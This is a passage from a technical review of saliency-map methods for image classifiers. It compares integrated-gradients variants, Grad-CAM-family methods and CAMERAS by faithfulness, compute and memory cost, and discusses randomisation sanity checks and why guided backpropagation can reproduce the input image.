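A program has to replace the integral with a sum over $m$ points. If it samples at $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, one step gives 0 in this example, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Users can check the result by comparing the sum of the attributions with $f(x) - f(x')$, but a correct total does not guarantee that the individual attributions are correct.

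Multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$ is a weakness because, with a black baseline, the black parts of a dog get zero attribution even if the network relies on them. The extra passes also don't increase the map's resolution, since the input gradient already has one value per pixel.

### A counterexample and a reply

The example in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* where integrated gradients reverses the ranking of two inputs uses the function

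$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if both inputs are at most 1} \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if both inputs are above 1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. On the way to $(4, 4)$, the first quarter of the path has slopes of $(1, 3)$ and the rest has slopes of $(3, 1)$. The average is $(2.5, 1.5)$, and multiplying by 4 gives $(10, 6)$. On the way to $(1.5, 1.5)$, the slopes are $(1, 3)$ for two thirds of the path.

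| Input | Share of path with slopes (1, 3) | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2/3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 1/4 | 10 | 6 | 16 |

At all three points, a small change in $x_1$ affects the output three times as much as the same change in $x_2$. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore consider the attributions at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(2, 2)$ counter-intuitive. The function jumps to 0 where only one input exceeds 1, so no ReLU network can compute it exactly. However, a continuous function can have the same slopes around the path, and it would give the same attributions.

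Integrated gradients is meant to account for the whole change in output from the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets a user read each attribution as an input's contribution to that change. Most of the output of 6 at $(1.5, 1.5)$ builds up where $x_2$ has the steeper slope, so giving $x_2$ more credit is correct for this purpose. The plain gradient instead describes which input would matter most if the image changed slightly.

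This reply is sound, but it makes the result depend on the baseline and the path. Two thirds of the evidence at $(1.5, 1.5)$ comes from inputs that the user never supplied. For a photograph, these inputs would be dimmed copies, and a network's response to a nearly black picture of a dog may do little to explain why it classified the original as a dog.

The same example shows that attributions can have the correct total but rank the inputs incorrectly. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, the exact answer is $(2.5, 3.5)$, which adds up to 6. One step gives $(4.5, 1.5)$ and two steps give $(3, 3)$. Both also add up to 6, but one step reverses the ranking and two steps produce a tie.

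Completeness also doesn't determine which path to take. Sundararajan and colleagues show that every smooth path from baseline to image gives complete attributions, and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averaging over several paths allows other solutions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that proofs that single out integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

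### One pass instead of many

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, avoided the repeated passes by changing the network. In a ReLU network without biases, the class score scales with the image, so the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to the image and its average equals its value at the image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \qquad \text{for a baseline of } 0$$

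Hesse and colleagues trained networks without biases, for which one forward and one backward pass give the exact integral in integrated gradients. They trained new networks because deleting the biases of a trained one can ruin its accuracy, as Grabska-Barwińska found for networks with batch normalisation. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and the average relative difference between gradient times input and a numerical estimate of integrated gradients.

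| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The loss of accuracy ranges from 0.19 to 1.44 percentage points. On AlexNet without biases, the single pass also matched integrated gradients in quality. In one test, Hesse and colleagues blurred the least important pixels and measured how high the class score stayed. One pass scored 7.38, the same as integrated gradients with 128 passes, while random attributions scored 3.81. Integrated gradients did somewhat better on the ordinary AlexNet, with 7.57 on this test and better scores on the three others. However, scores from different networks are only roughly comparable.

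This approach suits people who train their own classifier, but it cannot explain one already in use. Its main purpose is to make attributions fast enough to use during training, for example to penalise a network for relying on the background. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training ResNet-50 with an older method that uses 32 gradient samples would take about 130 times as long. The single pass achieves completeness, but the resulting map is as speckled as one from integrated gradients. The baseline is also always zero, so pixels with values near zero tend to get low scores.

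### Better paths for the same number of passes

When a method uses 200 passes, its designer can choose the inputs at which to compute gradients. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced spectral integrated gradients in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, replacing the straight line with a path that adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail. They argue that the straight line introduces fine texture and noise early, which triggers erratic gradients.

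The method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into simple patterns, separately for each colour channel. Each pattern has a size, called its singular value. The largest pattern grows from nothing to full strength over the first 40% of the path. A pattern half as large grows between 30% and 70%, and the smallest patterns grow over the last 40%. The path's end points are unchanged, so completeness still holds.

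Kim and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. The table includes blur integrated gradients, whose path starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | ResNet18 | VGG-16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| Integrated gradients | 200 | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
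| Blur integrated gradients | 200 | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 200 | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Going from one gradient evaluation to 200 along a straight line raised the score by about 0.05. Changing the path raised it by a further 0.13 to 0.19 and increased running time by about 16%. The choice of path mattered more here than the extra passes. The advantage over the blurred path is less consistent, because blur integrated gradients scored higher with ResNet18 on two other datasets, of pets and flowers. Kim and colleagues state that the mathematics behind their path does not guarantee a faithful map.

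Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, kept the straight line but changed how each step shares out credit. If the class score rises by $\delta f$ in one step, their method (ERIG) gives pixel $i$ a share $w_i\,\delta f$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at that pixel and

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

The shares add up to 1, and a larger $\tau$ makes them more equal. An earlier method, IDGI, makes the shares proportional to $g_i^2$. The table gives results for a ResNet101, with overlap averaged over many thresholds.

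| Method | Gradient evaluations | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 50 | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.129 |
| Integrated gradients | 200 | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 |
| IDGI | 200 | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 |
| ERIG | 200 | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 |

On all six networks in the main comparison, SmoothGrad did worse than integrated gradients on insertion and deletion, but its maps overlapped the object more. ERIG and IDGI were almost equal on insertion and deletion. Across all networks and the three measures of this kind, ERIG's average lead over the next-best method was only 0.44%. Each ERIG step took up to about 25% longer than a step of integrated gradients.

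Myana and colleagues report much larger gains in stability, with ERIG's attributions changing about 47 times less than the next-best method's when they slightly altered the image. Part of this gain may come from ERIG's formula, which makes the map nearly uniform before rescaling when gradients are small, and a nearly uniform map changes little when the image changes. With their setting of $\tau = 3$, two pixels with gradients of 2 and 0 get 79% and 21% of the credit, so a pixel with no effect on the score still receives some. If the gradients are 0.2 and 0, the shares are 50.3% and 49.7%.

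### Averaging Grad-CAM maps

Path averaging can also be applied to Grad-CAM. As Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022) explain in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, Integrated Grad-CAM runs the network on images interpolated between a baseline and the input, makes a Grad-CAM map for each and averages the maps. The method uses each activation's change from the baseline instead of the activation itself. It is meant to avoid gradients that vanish when the output saturates. The map's grid stays the same size, so the extra passes add no detail.

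This problem doesn't arise at conv5 of ResNet-50, where the gradient is the same for every copy. Integrated Grad-CAM can still give a different map there, but only because the activations change along the path.

RSI-Grad-CAM instead integrates the gradients over the changes in activation and uses the results as channel weights. Lucas and colleagues report that its maps are better focused than Grad-CAM's. They also point out that it is hard to say which activations in a hidden layer would represent the absence of a feature. In *Expected Grad-CAM*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) object that a fixed baseline underestimates features that resemble it, so they draw many baselines from a reference set of images.

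Augmented Grad-CAM uses repeated passes to increase resolution. It makes coarse maps for shifted and rotated copies of the image, then solves for a finer map consistent with all of them. The coarse grid falls differently over the object in each copy, so the maps together provide information that interpolating a single map cannot.

### CAMERAS

CAMERAS gets a finer grid more directly, by enlarging the image. ResNet-50's last layer has 7×7 locations for an image 224 pixels across and 32×32 for one 1,000 pixels across. The method works as follows:

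1. Enlarge the image by bilinear interpolation and run a forward pass.
2. Skip this size if the network's prediction has changed.
3. Run a backward pass to the last convolutional layer.
4. Enlarge the activations and gradients to the original image size.
5. Repeat for several sizes, average the activations and gradients separately, multiply the two averages at each location, add up the channels and set negative values to zero.

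Jalwana and colleagues use seven steps and a maximum of about 1,000 pixels a side, because the results stopped improving beyond that. The rule printed in their paper exceeds this maximum. At step $t$ it adds $142(t - 1)$ pixels to the previous size, which gives 224, 366, 650 and 1,076 for the first four steps and 3,206 for the seventh. They probably intended to add these amounts to the original size, which would give seven evenly spaced sizes from 224 to 1,076. The published code is therefore a better source for the sizes than the printed rule.

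The difference matters because the number of multiply-adds grows with the area of the image. With even steps, the seven forward passes need about as many multiply-adds as 70 passes at the normal size, but the printed rule would raise that to about 400 passes.

Jalwana and colleagues argue that averaging over image sizes preserves the spatial detail in the gradients while reducing their noise. On ResNet-50 the gradients have no spatial detail, so CAMERAS reduces to an average of CAM maps from images of different sizes, with negative values set to zero at the end. Any improvement over Grad-CAM must then come from the activations of the enlarged copies.

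The improvement was large in the pointing game. Each cell gives the accuracy on all images, then on difficult ones.

| Method | Pascal VOC, VGG-16 | Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
| CAMERAS | 86.2 / 76.2 | 94.2 / 88.8 | 55.4 / 50.7 | 69.9 / 66.4 |

Jalwana and colleagues describe the method as consistently superior, but on VGG-16 it did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on the full VOC set, and a perturbation method reached 88.0. They attribute the larger gain on ResNet-50 to that network being the better classifier, but its last layer is also coarser, so it may benefit more from a finer grid. The comparison does not include a test with just one enlarged copy, which would show whether seven sizes are necessary.

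They also claim that adding larger copies can only make the result more accurate, because interpolating from a finer grid produces less error. This assumes that all sizes give versions of the same underlying map. But the filters keep their size while the object grows, so a channel that responded to a whole face may cover only an eye in the enlarged copy. Skipping sizes that change the prediction removes the worst cases, but the network can give the same label at different sizes for different reasons.

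To check that the maps depend on the network's learned weights, Jalwana and colleagues randomised a ResNet's layers one after another, starting with the final layer. Their example maps break down as soon as the final layer is randomised. This is expected from the formula for ResNet-50, because the final layer's weights multiply the activation maps directly.

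## What does each method cost per image?

Methods can be compared across different computers by measuring their computation in forward passes of ResNet-50 (3.8 billion multiply-adds each). An input-gradient map takes the equivalent of about 2 forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and one for the backward pass.

### Costs in forward passes

The table shows how much computation a backward pass through ResNet-50 takes, depending on the layer where it stops. The figures follow from the layer sizes, assuming that the gradient of a convolution takes as many multiply-adds as the convolution itself.

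| Backward pass ends at | Grid | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 7×7 | under 0.001 |
| conv4 | 14×14 | 0.19 |
| conv3 | 28×28 | 0.55 |
| conv2 | 56×56 | 0.80 |
| conv1 | 112×112 | 0.97 |
| Pixels | 224×224 | 1.00 |

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM at conv5 therefore take barely more compute than classifying the image. LayerCAM's backward pass has to reach the earliest layer it uses, so the method takes 1.8 times the compute of a classification if that layer is conv2 and almost 2 times if it is conv1. This is hardly less than the input gradient takes. Still, a method that needs one forward and one backward pass takes at most twice the compute of a classification, however fine its grid.

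Methods that use repeated passes need much more computation. SmoothGrad takes 100 units with 50 noisy copies. Integrated gradients takes 400 units with 200 steps, and between 40 and 600 over the range of 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. CAMERAS takes about 70 units because it enlarges the image.

Myana and colleagues combined path methods with noisy copies of the image and kept the total to 200 forward and backward passes by using 10 copies with 20 steps each. They consider 20 steps the minimum for a reliable approximation of the integral.

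### What FullGrad adds to the plain gradient

FullGrad needs one forward and one backward pass, the same as the input gradient, because the backward pass already computes the gradient at every convolutional layer. The program only has to use these gradients before discarding them. ResNet-50's 53 convolutional layers have about 10.6 million outputs per image, each with one gradient. Taking absolute values, rescaling and adding requires several operations per gradient, or around 60 million in total, which is less than 2% of a forward pass.

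Enlarging the maps can take far more computation. Bilinear interpolation takes about four multiply-adds per pixel, so enlarging all 26,560 channels of ResNet-50 separately takes 5.3 billion, more than the forward pass. Summing the channels at each grid size before enlarging them reduces this to about a million.

The difference in memory is just as large. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its 13 convolutional layers. Enlarged to 224×224, each channel has 50,176 four-byte values, so holding them all at once takes 848 MB. Summing each layer's channels before enlarging them leaves 13 maps, which take 2.6 MB. For ResNet-50, the corresponding figures are 5.3 GB and 10.6 MB.

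Nearly all of the memory in the wasteful version holds interpolated values. Before enlargement, the gradients take 54 MB in VGG-16 and 42 MB in ResNet-50. A program doesn't need to keep all of these either, because rescaling a channel requires only that channel's minimum and maximum. It can process each layer as soon as the backward pass reaches it, add the result to a running total and free the memory.

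CAMERAS has a similar problem that is harder to avoid. It enlarges the activations and gradients and then multiplies them, so it generally cannot sum the channels before enlarging. With the 2,048 channels of conv5, each of its two running averages takes 411 MB.

### Storage for the backward pass

Storing the output of each convolution in ResNet-50 for the backward pass takes 42 MB per image, and programs often store other values too, such as the ReLU outputs. Grad-CAM at conv5 needs only the last layer's activations and gradients, which take 0.4 MB each.

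Storage grows with the area of the image. A satellite picture of 4,000×4,000 pixels would need about 13.5 GB for the same layers. Mundhenk and colleagues note that even powerful hardware can run out of memory on satellite images. They also mention robots and phones, whose processors may barely keep up with the video they classify. A full backward pass can cause such a device to drop frames, and some devices lack the memory to run one.

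Running many copies in parallel multiplies the memory needed. Fifty noisy copies for SmoothGrad take 2.1 GB, and 200 path points for integrated gradients take 8.5 GB. Smaller batches need less memory but usually more time.

### When Grad-CAM runs the whole backward pass

Grad-CAM saves computation by stopping the backward pass at the target layer, but software does not always stop it there. In PyTorch, a neural network library, programs usually start a backward pass by calling `backward()` on the class score. This computes gradients for every parameter marked as trainable, which by default includes the filters in all layers. A program can read the gradient at conv5 with a hook, a function that PyTorch runs when that gradient becomes available, but the backward pass then continues to conv1.

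A full training backward pass also does more work in each layer than Grad-CAM or an input-gradient map needs. Training requires gradients with respect to both the filters and the activations, and each takes about as many multiply-adds as the forward convolution. The full pass, which Grad-CAM doesn't need, therefore takes about 2 units and raises Grad-CAM's total from 1 to 3. An input-gradient map takes less than 3 units if it skips the filter gradients.

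Calling `torch.autograd.grad` with only the target layer's activations as inputs stops the backward pass at that layer. This doesn't save memory, because PyTorch stores intermediate values during the forward pass. To save memory too, a program can run the network up to conv5 with gradient recording off, then turn it on for the remaining layers.

### SMOE Scale's operation counts

SMOE Scale uses only the forward pass, and Mundhenk and colleagues counted the operations that its five-layer statistic adds to that pass in ResNet-50.

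| Grid | Computing the statistic | Rescaling the map | Enlarging and combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112×112 | 3,223,808 | 150,528 | 225,792 |
| 56×56 | 3,214,400 | 37,632 | 338,688 |
| 28×28 | 1,606,416 | 9,408 | 338,688 |
| 14×14 | 803,012 | 2,352 | 338,688 |
| 7×7 | 401,457 | 588 | 338,688 |

The total is 11 million operations if a logarithm counts as one operation. Logarithms and the error function used for rescaling take longer than additions, and a pessimistic allowance for both raises the total to 39 million. SMOE Scale therefore adds 0.3% to 1.0% to the forward pass, whereas full-gradient methods add 100% or more, according to Mundhenk and colleagues. The two finest grids account for about 70% of the work on the statistic because they have the most activations.

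Mundhenk and colleagues conclude that SMOE Scale is 97 to 344 times faster than methods with a full backward pass, and 1,456 to 5,181 times faster than SmoothGrad with 15 copies. These ratios compare only the work added to the first forward pass, which every map also requires. With that pass included, SMOE Scale takes about 1.01 units, the input gradient takes 2, and SmoothGrad with 15 copies takes 30. SMOE Scale is then about twice as fast as the input gradient and about 30 times as fast as SmoothGrad. The published ratios still apply to a device that already classifies every frame and has little spare capacity.

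The extra memory is about 117 KB, which matches the size of the five small maps plus one more 112×112 array. It excludes the final 224×224 map, which takes another 200 KB. All these figures are counts of operations or bytes, and the paper's ratings of "fast", "medium" and "slow" are expected orders of magnitude rather than measured times.

### Measured times

*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several CAM methods on 224×224 images. The main network was ResNet-50, and the paper does not state the batch size. It lists the GPU as an Nvidia RTX 1080 Ti, which is not a real product name and could mean a GTX 1080 Ti or an RTX 2080 Ti.

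Score-CAM uses no gradients and weights each channel by the network's score for the image masked with that channel's activation map.

| Method | ImageNet, seconds | Pascal VOC, seconds | PlantVillage, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Group-CAM | 0.498 | 0.554 | 0.368 |
| Score-CAM | 4.036 | 4.085 | 1.936 |
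| Fusion-CAM | 4.219 | 4.199 | 1.962 |

The first three methods need the same passes and differ only in how they calculate the channel weights, yet Grad-CAM++ took 64% longer than Grad-CAM on ImageNet and the same time on Pascal VOC. Score-CAM took half as long on PlantVillage, a set of leaf photographs, as on ImageNet, although all images were the same size. Something other than the methods must have affected these times, so a difference of less than about a factor of two in this table is weak evidence that one method is faster than another.

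Score-CAM took 144 times as long as Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The difference in the number of passes is even larger, because at conv5 Score-CAM needs a forward pass for each of 2,048 channels. If Dekdegue and colleagues used that layer, each Score-CAM pass took only about 2 milliseconds, compared with 28 for Grad-CAM's single forward and backward pass. This is probably because Score-CAM can process many masked images in parallel, whereas a single image leaves most of a graphics processor idle, so the fixed delay for starting each operation makes up much of the time.

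The methods were scored by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, on a 100-point scale. Score-CAM took longer than Grad-CAM but scored only slightly higher on ImageNet, with 43.8 against 43.0. The gain was larger on Pascal VOC, with 55.7 against 47.1. Group-CAM reduces the number of passes by masking the image with groups of similar channels. It scored 47.6 on ImageNet in about an eighth of Score-CAM's time, but only 50.4 on Pascal VOC. Fusion-CAM, which merges a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map, scored highest on both datasets, at 47.9 and 56.8, but computing the Score-CAM map takes up nearly all of its running time.

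The most fully described measurements for path methods come from Myana and colleagues, who used 1,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet101, a batch size of 64 and an Nvidia A100 processor with 40 GB of memory. The last column below is their time per step multiplied by 200, the number of steps they used in their other experiments.

| Method | Milliseconds per step | Seconds for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.586 | 0.32 |
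| IDGI | 1.894 | 0.38 |
| ERIG | 1.983 | 0.40 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 9.372 | 1.87 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 31.682 | 6.34 |

All five methods compute one gradient per step, yet the slowest took 20 times as long as the fastest. The first three set every point on the path in advance, so they can process the points in batches. Guided integrated gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, so it must finish each step before choosing the next point. Blur integrated gradients can use batches but must blur the image at every step. The earlier comparison gave blur and spectral integrated gradients equal numbers of gradient evaluations, but their running times may have differed greatly, because Kim and colleagues' spectral method decomposes the image only once.

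Plain SmoothGrad would take about 0.08 seconds per image with the 50 noisy copies that Myana and colleagues used, at 1.586 milliseconds per copy. The copies need a quarter of the passes of 200-step integrated gradients, and a program can batch them because they do not depend on each other. Myana and colleagues left SmoothGrad out of the timing and called it extremely slow because it needs many independent passes, but the pass count does not support this for plain SmoothGrad.

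In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) measured a smaller gap between a CAM method and integrated gradients. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, Grad-CAM++ took 0.020 seconds and integrated gradients took 0.099 seconds. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the image, took 0.032 seconds. Karimzadeh and colleagues do not state which of their two networks they timed, how many steps or samples they used, or the batch size.

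Their table gives the average runtime "for processing 10 images", which could mean the time per image or for all ten. It is probably the time per image, because a separate plot of ten individual images shows runs of their own method stopping at around 8 seconds, close to the table's figure of 8.6 seconds for that method. The method takes about 1,000 iterations to fit a smooth outline around the region that preserves the network's internal representation of the image.

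None of these three studies timed FullGrad or LayerCAM. Both should take about as long as an input-gradient map if the software sums the channels before enlarging the result. A FullGrad program that enlarges every channel separately could take much longer, so a single published time would depend as much on the program as on the method.

### Comparing the methods

Running times from different papers cannot be ranked together. Integrated gradients took 0.099 seconds on an RTX 3090 in one paper and 0.32 seconds on an A100 in another, although the A100 is more powerful for this kind of work. The slower time was for a ResNet101 with 200 steps, and the faster one was for an unstated number of steps on a network that may have been smaller. With 200 steps, integrated gradients needs about 400 times as many multiply-adds as Grad-CAM on the same network, yet the faster time is only 3.5 times the 0.028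 seconds that Dekdegue and colleagues reported for Grad-CAM. Batching would reduce the difference in running time by an amount that depends on the processor and its memory.

The table below is for ResNet-50 and one 224×224 image, except that the measured times come from the networks described above. The memory figures include the main arrays needed for the map, stored as 32-bit numbers, but not the network's weights. They assume that the backward pass stops at the target layer and that the program stores nothing for earlier layers. In each range, the lower figure is for processing one copy at a time and the higher for processing all copies together.

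| Method | Passes | Cost in forward passes | Finest grid | Memory | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOE Scale | 1 forward | 1.00–1.01 | 112×112 | 0.1 MB | none |
| Grad-CAM at conv5 | 1 forward, 1 very short backward | 1.00 | 7×7 | 0.8 MB | 0.028 s on a "1080 Ti" |
| Grad-CAM++ at conv5 | 1 forward, 1 very short backward | 1.00 | 7×7 | 0.8 MB | 0.046 s on a "1080 Ti"; 0.020 s on an RTX 3090 |
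| LayerCAM from conv2 | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | 1.8 | 56×56 | about 25 MB | none |
| Input gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 | 224×224 | 42 MB | none |
| FullGrad | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2.0 | 224×224, but 14×14 or coarser for 81% of channels | 42 MB; over 5 GB if every channel is enlarged separately | none |
| CAMERAS, seven sizes | 7 forward, 7 very short backward | about 70 | about 34×34 | 0.8 GB | none |
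| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 forward, 50 backward | 100 | 224×224 | 42 MB–2.1 GB | none |
| Integrated gradients, 200 steps | 200 forward, 200 backward | 400 | 224×224 | 42 MB–8.5 GB | 0.32 s on an A100; 0.099 s on an RTX 3090 with an unknown number of steps |
| Score-CAM at conv5 | about 2,050 forward | about 2,050 | 7×7 | 0.4 GB for all masks at once | 4.036 s on a "1080 Ti" |

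## Which sanity checks should a map pass, and what does passing show?

Extra computation is wasted if the resulting map would look the same for a network that had learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing for this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers or by retraining the network on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, although they produce clean, sharp maps.

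### The randomisation tests

The main weight test, cascading randomisation, works as follows:

1. Compute the map for an image and a class on the trained network.
2. Replace the final layer's weights with random values and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Randomise the next block down as well, compute the map again, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

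Randomising the layers cumulatively took 17 stages on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. A layer-by-layer version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others trained, to show which layers the map depends on.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it was over 95% accurate on the training set. Such a network has memorised its training images and performs at chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images. They used small networks and two simple datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The test requires retraining, and *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls it extremely time-consuming.

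Of the similarity measures Adebayo and colleagues used, Spearman rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM) matter most here. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the two rankings, giving 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers computed it with both signed scores and absolute values. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps in small windows, giving 1 for identical maps.

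The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, however many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several blocks were randomized, and SSIM and the absolute rank correlation stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

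In the label test, the input gradient changed substantially and Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too, but they still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, so a person could mistake them for a sensible explanation.

The gradient map of an untrained convolutional layer can outline edges in an image. Suppose an untrained one-dimensional filter computes $2x_i - x_{i+1}$, followed by a ReLU, and the network sums the results. Where the image is uniformly bright, every ReLU is active and each pixel's gradient is $2 - 1 = 1$. If the brightness jumps from 1 to 3, the filter gives $2 - 3 = -1$ at the jump and that ReLU switches off. The gradients along the row are then 1, 1, −1, 2, 1, 1, which marks the edge.

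### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass at each ReLU. The ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only if it was active in the forward pass. An older method, the deconvolutional network, passes only positive signals, whether or not the ReLU was active. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions.

| Input to the ReLU | Signal from the layer above | Ordinary gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
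|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues point out that the altered rule cannot identify negative influences on the output. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found a more serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues summarize their work as showing that the method partly recovers the input image and that, under certain conditions, its maps do not depend on the weights, particularly when the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

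A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be a patch of the image and $w_i$ the filters of the first layer, without biases. The backward pass multiplies each active filter by the signal $r_i$ that reaches it and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{i:\; w_i^T x > 0} r_i\, w_i$$

A filter is active only if it matches the patch to some extent. If the filters are random draws from a standard normal distribution, the average active filter therefore points in the direction of the patch:

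$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \,\mathbb{1}(w^T x > 0)\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

In guided backpropagation, no $r_i$ is negative, so the sum tends to reproduce the patch. Ordinary gradients can be positive or negative, and if the two balance out, the patch disappears from the sum. The later layers and the chosen class affect guided backpropagation's map only through the sizes of the $r_i$, and the differences in size largely average out.

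Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The Grad-CAM map changes slowly from pixel to pixel, so nearly all the fine detail in the product comes from the guided backpropagation map, which barely depends on the class. Randomising the weights can change which regions are bright, but the edges within them remain.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that other altered backward rules fail for a related reason. It proves this for the rule that Relevance-CAM uses, which counts only positive contributions. Under that rule, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices turns almost every starting signal in the same direction. For example, suppose a layer has two units and two inputs, and each unit passes 60% of its signal to its matching input and 40% to the other. After three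 such layers, a signal that started entirely on "cat" has become (0.504, 0.496), and one that started entirely on "dog" has become (0.496, 0.504).

In VGG-16, this rule produced almost indistinguishable maps for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel. Relevance-CAM starts the other classes at negative values, which can cancel the part of the signal that the classes share. Subtracting the two signals above leaves (0.008, −0.008), and rescaling makes the difference visible again. The proof does not cover guided backpropagation, so Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' analysis for that method.

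### Does the result depend on the task?

Maps from a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the digit in an MNIST image because the image contains nothing else. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that such similarity comes from the task and does not show that the method ignores the network. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses.

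Researchers designed tasks for which a trained network's map should highlight different regions from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, guided backpropagation's maps for this network differed clearly from those for a random one. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a chosen group of classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy on this task. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both photographs for a random network and for one without fine-tuning.

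These examples refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they don't show whether it can explain a particular class score. Training on the paired photographs can leave the convolutional layers unresponsive to baboons, and a map of whatever those layers respond to would then omit the baboon for every class. Sixt and colleagues randomised only VGG-16's final layer, so the two networks they compared had identical convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation's maps did not change. That result is harder to attribute to the choice of task.

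The result of a sanity check can also depend on the network's architecture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, rated how much the maps changed on three object detectors. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the same as integrated gradients, but only 1 on Faster R-CNN, where integrated gradients scored 5. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation's altered rule never applies and the method becomes the ordinary gradient. Its high score there therefore doesn't show how it behaves on a ReLU network.

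### Signs and multiplication by the image

Multiplying a gradient by the image copies the image's structure into the map, which explains the mixed results of integrated gradients and gradient times input. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are white (1), the rest are black (0), and two networks have gradients drawn independently from a normal distribution. The expected correlation between their gradient-times-input maps is 0 if the signs are kept. It rises to about 0.58 if absolute values are taken, because both maps are zero at the same black pixels.

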